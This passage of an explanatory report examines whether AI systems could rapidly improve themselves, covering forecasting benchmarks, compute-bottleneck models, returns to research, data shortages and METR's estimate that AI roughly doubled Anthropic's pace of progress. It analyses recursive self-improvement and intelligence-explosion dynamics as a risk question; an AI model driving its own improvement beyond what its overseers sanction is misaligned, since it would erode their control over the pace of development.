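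Ranking experiments well is also easier than predicting what the best one will produce. In experiments that used reinforcement learning to improve a model's programming, the records raised Claude's rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. The average error in its predictions of the change in score fell from 6.0 percentage points, but was still 4.2. An AI could therefore choose the best available design for its successor and still misjudge how capable the successor would be.

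### Forecasting discoveries

Models did much worse on CUSP, a test that Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. The test turns 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions. GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time when it chose which of four methods led to a result, but only 49.1% of the time when it predicted whether a result would appear by a certain date. Always answering "no" to the date questions would have scored 57%.

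One yes-or-no question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug could strengthen painkillers in mice without worsening their side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, reasoning that such a specific finding was unlikely, but the finding appeared. In an altered version of the question, the drugs did not strengthen the painkillers. The model answered yes and was wrong again.

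Doubting a very specific prediction is usually sensible, so the first answer was not foolish. The overall score also measures more than foresight, since GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on results from before its training data ended, some of which it could have read about.

The questions were not impossible. When Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 results in AI research, the people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%. The people had instructions to skip results they recognized, but they may have half-remembered others. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026.

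The models tended to predict dates that were too late. GPT-5.4's predictions were late by a median of 6.5 months. Some of this bias is unavoidable because the test includes only results that had already appeared. A question about the future of AI avoids that problem. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer use, was 79.6%, Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is only one question, but it is close to asking an AI what its successors will be able to do.

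### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, and nearly all the other models were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. *TASTE* estimates that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

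TASTE judges a model's answers against a researcher's opinion of proposed experiments. Nobody ran those experiments, so it doesn't test whether a model can predict experimental results. Baig and colleagues report that one researcher's first preference matched those of others only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and the team kept only confident judgments. It rose further when the team kept only pairs of proposals with a clear difference in scores.

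The models also gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared one. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion, since the people spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web.

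### Why the results differ

The good results came from models trained on the outcomes of real experiments. In the study by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was also near chance before this training. TASTE had no outcomes to learn from, and showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped only some of them. The models often used crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

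The questions also differ in how much a forecaster has to know. To compare two methods on the same benchmarks, a model needs to understand only the methods and the tests. To predict whether a discovery will appear by December, it also needs to know who is working on it and how soon they will publish. Choosing from four methods on CUSP is also easier than proposing one, because the correct method is listed. When GPT-5.4 had to propose a method, its answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists had done. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that AI agents could match the broad directions of later research but fell far behind human researchers on concrete approaches.

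An AI improving itself would often face the easier kind of forecasting question. It would choose which experiments to run, so it wouldn't have to guess what other laboratories were doing, and it could learn from the outcomes. This advantage would be smaller for goals that are hard to measure, such as safety, and for research that takes years to produce results.

### What partial foresight is worth

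An AI with imperfect foresight can still save a lot of experiments. Suppose one idea in ten would work, and a developer can afford to test only one of every 16 ideas. The AI compares the 16 in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the developer tests the winner. Let p be the share of working ideas at the start of a round, and a the probability that the AI picks the working idea when only one of a pair works. After the round, the share is

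p² + 2p(1 − p)a

The first term covers pairs in which both ideas work, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. If a is 77%, the share rises from 10% to 15% after one round, then to 22%, 31% and 42% over the next three. The table gives the result after four rounds for other levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of the AI's choices | Share of tested ideas that work | Average tests per success |
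|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10% | 10 |
| 60% | 19% | 5.3 |
| 77% | 42% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 65% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 81% | 1.2 |

A judge with an accuracy of only 60% would nearly halve the number of tests. But even a perfect judge would sometimes choose an idea that fails, because 19% of the groups contain no working idea.

The calculation probably overstates the benefit. It assumes that the AI's mistakes in different rounds are independent, but an AI that overrated complicated ideas would do so in every round. It also compares the AI with random choice, even though human researchers already reject many bad ideas before testing them.

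*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on eight AI research problems. Each model designed a series of experiments, seeing the results as it went along, while a separate AI agent did the programming. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Skill at choosing experiments therefore multiplies the effect of computing power, as *TastyBench* also argues.

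The multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But the models' final scores on the same problems have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, so it is hard to tell whether the underlying skill is improving faster.

Even with better selection, a developer still has to test the chosen ideas. At 77% accuracy, 58 of every 100 chosen ideas fail, and without tests the developer would not know which ones. The uncertainty grows as untested changes accumulate. If a successor included five changes, each with an independent 42% chance of working, all five would work only 1.3% of the time.

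Self-improvement would also make old records less useful. Wang and colleagues measured every change in a set of experiments against the same starting model. A self-improving AI would keep replacing its starting model, and a change that helped one version could be useless or harmful in the next, as Muon was for Nanochat. The AI would need some new trials in each generation just to keep its predictions accurate.

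## Does the need for experiments keep self-improvement slow?

The need for experiments limits how fast AI systems could improve themselves, but it doesn't by itself make the process slow. A successor may take months to train and test and still be much better than the system before it. Researchers disagree about how many of the experiments have to be large and slow. They have little data to settle this, because AI companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power between research and training.

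The argument for a slow takeoff is that an AI designing its successor would still have to train and test it, and thinking faster would not make the chips run faster.

Suppose each new system takes two months to design and four months to train and test. If AI makes the design work 100 times faster, it takes about 15 hours, but the whole cycle falls only from six months to just over four, which is about 1.5 times as fast. No further speed-up in design could bring the cycle below four months.

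This arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the length of one round. The rate of progress also depends on how much each round achieves, and a better researcher may find a much better design in the same four months. Rounds could also get shorter, because an AI might learn to stop failing runs early or improve an existing model through post-training instead of pretraining a new one.

### How short the rounds would have to become

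Some models of self-improvement predict a mathematical singularity, in which capability rises beyond every limit by a definite date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is harder than those models suggest. They treat improvement as continuous, but it comes in rounds, and a singularity would require infinitely many rounds in a finite time.

A singularity is possible if the rounds of self-improvement shorten fast enough. If the first takes 6 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, they last 6, 4.2, 2.9 months and so on. The total never exceeds 6/(1 − 0.7) = 20 months, however many rounds there are. The same gain from each round would then be enough for a singularity.

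Infinitely many rounds don't always fit into a finite time, even if each round is shorter than the last. Suppose each round takes six months divided by its number, so the rounds last 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on. The first hundred rounds then take 31 months and the first thousand take 45, but the total keeps growing without limit.

Any fixed minimum length for a round also rules out a singularity. In the 20-month example, a one-month minimum would start to matter after the sixth round, about 18 months in. There would then be 12 rounds a year, and if each one doubled the software's efficiency, it would still improve 4,096-fold in a year.

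Growth can be faster than that even if rounds never get shorter. Suppose a system starts with a capability of 2, in arbitrary units, and each round adds the square of its current level. If every round takes four months, its capability rises from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, in 16 months.

Ord thinks there is probably a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. An AI can rewrite the software that connects it to its tools in seconds, but he expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Designing better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up while the rounds got shorter, settle at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off.

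*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* similarly argues that every feedback loop eventually meets a limit, as smartphone sales did when the market was full. This is probably true, but it doesn't indicate how far AI would get before reaching its limit. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. A minimum generation time therefore implies a slow takeoff only if that time is long and each generation brings a modest gain.

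### How much more researchers could achieve with the same chips

Experiments also use up computing power. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait for a turn. Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields. Tom Davidson applies a standard one to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

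Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labor, human or AI. All three equal 1 at the start. The constant a sets the relative importance of computing power, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and Y has a ceiling when either input stays fixed.

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the formula becomes Y = 2/(1/K + 1/L). A hundred times as much labor with the same computing power multiplies the pace by 2/(1 + 0.01), or 1.98, and even unlimited labor can only double it. The table shows how much the result depends on ρ when a is 0.5 and computing power stays the same.

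| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labor | Pace with a million times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |

Skeptics cite an estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. If AI research were similar, software progress could become at most about six times as fast without more chips. Davidson says economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15.

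He gives several reasons for not applying these figures to AI. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labor to capital typically changed by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could increase labor a millionfold. The studies also measured the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And AI researchers can test an idea on a small model first, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

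These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing estimates, but they don't provide a better estimate. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, largely because he finds a speed ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He based these judgments on conversations with AI researchers and his own thinking about what they could do with abundant labor. His range for ρ is therefore based on his view of the ceiling and isn't separate evidence for it.

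The ceiling also applies only while computing power stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. More capable AI can earn money to buy more chips, although building chips takes longer than improving software.

### What the companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing and researchers' labor can substitute for each other in AI research. They collected estimates of staff, wages and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and examined how the companies responded as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

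Their results are elasticities of substitution, equal to 1/(1 − ρ). A value above 1 means labor can replace computing power well enough that there is no ceiling, while a value below 1 means there is one. They obtained 2.58 with one method and −0.10 with another.

The first method counts computing power directly. When labor became 1% more expensive relative to computing, the companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee, which suggests they could easily substitute one for the other.

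The second method, which assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

To see why the methods give different results, suppose that the price of an hour on a chip falls to a tenth while the largest training runs become 100 times bigger. An experiment of the largest size then costs ten times as much. Suppose also that companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If the relevant input is chip time, they are spending a growing share on something that has become cheaper, as we would expect if it can replace labor. If the relevant input is large experiments, they are spending a growing share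 on something that has become more expensive, which suggests that they can't do without it.

The data, 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Even that year's ratio is uncertain, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

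The first estimate isn't very stable either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently.

### Getting more from each experiment

If small training runs can stand in for large ones, researchers can test many more ideas with the same chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that small runs work better for testing some ideas than others. At large scale, the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, helps as much as a 10- to 50-fold increase in computing power. But some improvements that depend on scale gave small models little benefit or made them worse.

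In a LessWrong discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a commenter replied that researchers can discover an idea in a small model even if it works less well there than in a large one. The Transformer and two other major advances first appeared in experiments that would take about an hour on one modern chip and were roughly ten million times smaller than the largest current training runs.

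Researchers can use small experiments to test a new design if its benefit changes predictably with model size. If the design saves 5% of the computing power in a tiny model, 10% in one ten times larger and 15% in one a hundred times larger, it is a good candidate for a bigger test. Small experiments would not reveal the benefit of a design that does nothing until models are 10,000 times larger, and nobody knows how many undiscovered improvements are of that kind.

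Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can train twice as many such models. But this doesn't help if researchers always need experiments close to the size of the largest model. A company with enough chips for ten full-size training runs still has enough for only ten after it discovers a better algorithm, although all ten models will be more capable.

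Davidson replies that, by this argument, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers can now run fewer experiments of nearly that size, yet progress hasn't slowed. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which no increase in staff could have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, since the number of researchers rose quickly over the same years.

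Running experiments in parallel saves time but not computing power. A company can finish ten month-long experiments in one month if it has enough chips to run them all at once and none depends on another's result. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that some discoveries have to come in sequence. They point out that even an unlimited number of copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes.

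An AI that chooses experiments well learns more with the same number of chips, and on some research problems the best models have begun to choose experiments better than human experts do. Each of these methods makes the speed of progress depend less on the number of chips, though none removes the need for experiments.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

Progress could slow down even if researchers could run plenty of experiments with little compute, because they tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. Progress speeds up if the next doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last.

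The returns parameter, r, measures this as the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The table shows what happens if the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| r | Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first four doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
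| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |

When r is 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last, but twice as many AI researchers do it, so it takes 0.7 times as long. When r is 0.5, the work grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. Any r above 1 gives a self-sustaining acceleration, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion because it needs no additional chips.

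These are doubling times, not generation times. Doublings can get faster even if every generation takes the same amount of time, because each generation achieves more than the last. An r above 1 therefore implies acceleration, but not a singularity if training takes some minimum amount of time.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and most of the ranges around them include 1. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4. Researchers have to infer these figures from rough measures such as the number of published papers, which leave out ideas borrowed from other fields.

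Most of the estimates also treat research as if it depended only on labor. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of AI companies' research spending. Under a common economic assumption, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips would then increase research effort by only 26%. With an r of 2, the next doubling of efficiency would take 1.4 times as much work, but research effort would be only 1.26 times as great, so the doubling would take 12% longer than the last. Accounting for computing in this way in effect cuts r to a third of its value, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

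Their calculation uses ρ = 0, which gives a production function with no ceiling. So even if Davidson shows that there is no ceiling, that would not establish that progress would accelerate. The outcome depends on whether better algorithms also reduce the compute that useful experiments need. If every doubling of efficiency doubled the number of useful experiments as well as the number of AI researchers, research effort would double and the full value of r would apply. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, r is still reduced.

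Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, because more copies of an AI can't make up for tasks it can't do. Based on the growth of METR's time horizons, Tadepalli concluded that this is probably happening fast enough. The margin is smaller for efficiency, where the estimated return of 1.07 is barely above the threshold.

Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges. Tadepalli cautions that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power used for experiments. Its central estimate is 1.07, so even a small reduction to account for that computing power would push the result below 1.

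An r above 1 doesn't determine how far the acceleration would go. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Tadepalli's 49% comes from historical growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much today's models help with research. They break the feedback loop into steps and multiply the strengths of the steps. If the product is above 1, each gain causes a larger one.

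On their figures, a 1% increase in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. A 1% increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1%. The loop can therefore sustain itself if a 0.065-point gain makes research at least 1% more productive, which works out to about 15% per point.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic staff's own estimate that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefit of AI for programming was still uncertain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop would be a little over half as strong as required. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

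Naam concluded in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The formula used by Cunningham and colleagues would also give a shortfall of 5 to 10 times if AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, rather than four times. The choice of productivity figure matters far more than the other details of the calculation.

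Naam cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks as one reason for caution. In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models reached an 80% success rate without human help only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Full automation would require AI to complete long chains of such tasks.

This is good evidence that AI was not close to doing research alone, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because a model that needs frequent help can still make a researcher much more productive. The loop's strength can also change quickly. Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point of capability now adds more to research than it used to, in which case an average over the past two years understates the loop's current strength. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

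Ord shows that whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, so no single measurement can settle the question. Even if we knew whether the feedback loop is strong enough today, it may later strengthen, or weaken as easy improvements run out.

### The data that an AI would need

A successor also needs data to learn from. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that the necessary data often don't exist yet. AI research involves skills such as coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of the knowledge is in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done.

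Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. Developers might need months of recordings before they could start training on them, the first attempt would fail, and they would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks many such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, sees a similar shortage today. His company needs experts at attacking models to help train them to resist hidden malicious instructions, and few are available to hire.

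Davidson replies that human learning shows how much more efficient AI learning could be. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than self-driving cars have needed. If automated researchers found a learning method that efficient, a small amount of human data might be enough for each new skill. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, so they have the money and the motive to remove the bottleneck.

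Human learning proves that such efficiency is possible, but not that an AI could discover the method within months. And if the AI needed the missing data to become good at research, it couldn't rely on a method it hadn't discovered yet.

The data shortage should matter least where a computer can check the answers. An AI can write mathematical problems or programming tasks, keep the solutions that pass the check and train on those. A computer can also check some parts of AI research, such as making a program run faster. The TSMC example concerns chip manufacturing, which a software-only acceleration could do without, at least at first. The data argument is therefore stronger against the claim that AI will quickly become able to do every kind of work than against the claim that it will quickly improve at the checkable parts of AI research.

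### Gains that fail at scale or outside the laboratory

An AI may quickly find improvements by running small, easily scored experiments, but those improvements may not transfer to large models. Even if they do, they may add little to what the models can do outside AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of dependence on scale, in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. They cite evidence that past progress in algorithms depended partly on growth in scale. If so, historical rates of progress overstate what AI could achieve with the same chips.

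Progress can also stall if AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model involves two computations that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one of them almost free but can't improve the other, the total cost only halves. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already runs at half the speed a chip allows, AI can at most double the program's speed. Progress would then be rapid at first but end when the easy improvements run out.

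An improvement that works in the largest models may still have a narrow effect. The feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help with AI research, and these may improve faster than others because their results are easier to score. AI could then become much better at designing algorithms, and at related skills such as mathematics and programming, while improving slowly at work where success is hard to measure.

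Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But it might broaden if, for example, an AI that was trying only to raise benchmark scores discovered a way to learn from much less data, which would help it in almost every other field.

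## Is AI already speeding up its own development, and would an explosion be visible early?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development at Anthropic, though outsiders can't check by how much. The best estimate, from November 2026, is that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Benchmark scores alone could take a year or more to show whether such a speed-up is steady or explosive.

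### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff studied internal data that almost nobody outside Anthropic had seen. According to the summary Zvi quotes, the data included scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews with key employees. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

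METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

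METR explains that much of Anthropic's unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it all.

### Where the factor of two comes from

The calculation that is easiest for outsiders to follow uses AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark results. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, the later one is about 28.

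METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. They are therefore at the end of the trend line, where each score has a large effect on the slope. METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods and without certain benchmarks or models. Almost every version gave a factor of around two, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

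Toby Ord objects that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. He estimates that without that jump, progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. At 1.9 times the old rate of 15 points a year, scores rise by 28.5 points in a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend, and if its size explains all of that, the remaining 22.7 points are about 1.5 times the old rate. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but this doesn't rule out Ord's explanation, because a company can put an unusually large share of steadily growing compute into one model.

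Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the scores were only the part left unredacted. METR confirms that the redacted evidence made it take the factor of two more seriously. The reply is fair, but only METR and Anthropic can judge how strong it is.

The old rate may also be a poor baseline. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models, which could mean that Anthropic was catching up after a slow start. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate might be too high. Tadepalli, the economist who modeled the conditions for an intelligence explosion, tested the result on public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

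METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff who worked on the project share this view, but some disagreed, and the estimate was not calculated from a formula. Before seeing the evidence, the staff had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research tends to get harder and depends on compute.

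The judgment covers only well-specified tasks, which are easy to score, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. But AECI can also miss real gains. Rodriguez notes that mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Small differences in the estimate can matter because Anthropic has set itself a safety threshold at a twofold speed-up. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below that. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, and KSL quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the true factor in August was above or below two.

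### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR estimates that perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI. It reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. Training compute, for example, had not started growing faster. According to Rodriguez, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but they could not explain why it lasted.

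The timing also fits, since AECI began to rise faster around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Several researchers told METR that AI had sped up their work a lot. One said promising directions had emerged because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

However, METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, so the timing is weaker evidence than it first appears. The 80% figure can be right only if AI's contribution grew during 2026 while the other causes faded. An argument by elimination can also fail if nobody considered one of the possible causes, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning that outsiders would need to look for one.

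The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project infer from it that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. The following calculation gives the same figure. Speed-ups from separate causes multiply, so a total factor of 2 can be split into

2^0.8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 1.74 × 1.15 = 2

The first factor is the speedup caused by AI, and the second is the speedup that would remain without it. Adding 80% of the extra speed to 1 would give an AI-caused factor of 1.8. The choice between these methods matters much less than the uncertainty in the total speedup. If the AI share stays at 80%, which is itself a rough guess, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total implies an AI-caused factor of between 1.2 and 2.4.

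### Why reports of twelvefold productivity count for little

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's.

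People can misjudge even whether AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19% (results reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*).

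They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would only reduce a twelvefold gain to an eightfold one. The tools have also improved a lot since then. The trial is a good reason to distrust impressions, but it can't be used to correct the 2026 figures.

Respondents to a METR (2026) survey gave more modest estimates, saying that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about findings like those of the trial. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also criticized an earlier survey of the company's staff for its small sample, coarse answer choices and question framing.

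Even an accurate answer can mislead about how much AI speeds up research. If Claude makes a chart in an hour that would have taken a researcher 12 hours, the researcher may report a twelvefold gain, even though nobody would have made the chart without Claude. The gain may also apply to only part of the job. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only about 1.85 times as fast.

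Code records don't rely on people's memory, but they can still be a misleading measure of productivity. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

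Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that the eightfold increase implies that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. This assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. Under one common economic assumption, output grows by a factor of 8^s, where s is coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of the work, output doubles. But if AI uses twice as many lines for the same task, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output grows by a factor of only 1.6. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

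### From one researcher to the whole company

A company's progress speeds up by less than its engineers do. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast, overall progress became only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. It gives three reasons:

- Engineering is only part of research labor.
- Better algorithms depend on compute for experiments as well as on labor.
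- Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from more training compute and data.

A simple calculation shows how the gain shrinks at each step. Suppose engineering speeds up by a factor of E, research labor by L = E^0.7, and algorithmic progress by A = L^0.6. Overall progress then speeds up by a factor of 0.7A + 0.3, where the 0.3 is the part that AI does not affect. These values are only illustrative, but they reproduce the lower end of the essay's estimate.

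| Engineering | Research labor | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.15 times |
| 5.2 times | 3.2 times | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 5.7 times | 2.8 times | 2.3 times |

On these assumptions, research labor would have to become about three times as productive for AI to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues therefore stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The last row also shows that METR's factor of two and the staff's factor of 12 are closer than they look. This doesn't confirm the staff's figure, because different weights would give a different answer.

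Estimates differ on how much a given productivity gain speeds up overall AI progress. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one AI then provided. Staff were reporting a fourfold gain, so this implies a gain of about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expresses strong skepticism about this estimate and predicts that making labor 40 times faster would speed up progress by much more than a factor of two.

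Much of the disagreement could come from different views of how much a compute shortage would slow research. In the table's formula, 40 times the labor makes algorithmic progress 9 times as fast. But if labor and compute are strong complements (ρ = −1 in the production function used to model bottlenecks), the same increase makes it only 1.95 times as fast. METR's estimate, if right, is evidence against such a severe bottleneck. AI seems to have sped up overall progress about 1.7 times, even though staff reported a gain of only 12-fold rather than 40-fold, and probably overestimated it.

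### What AI does without people

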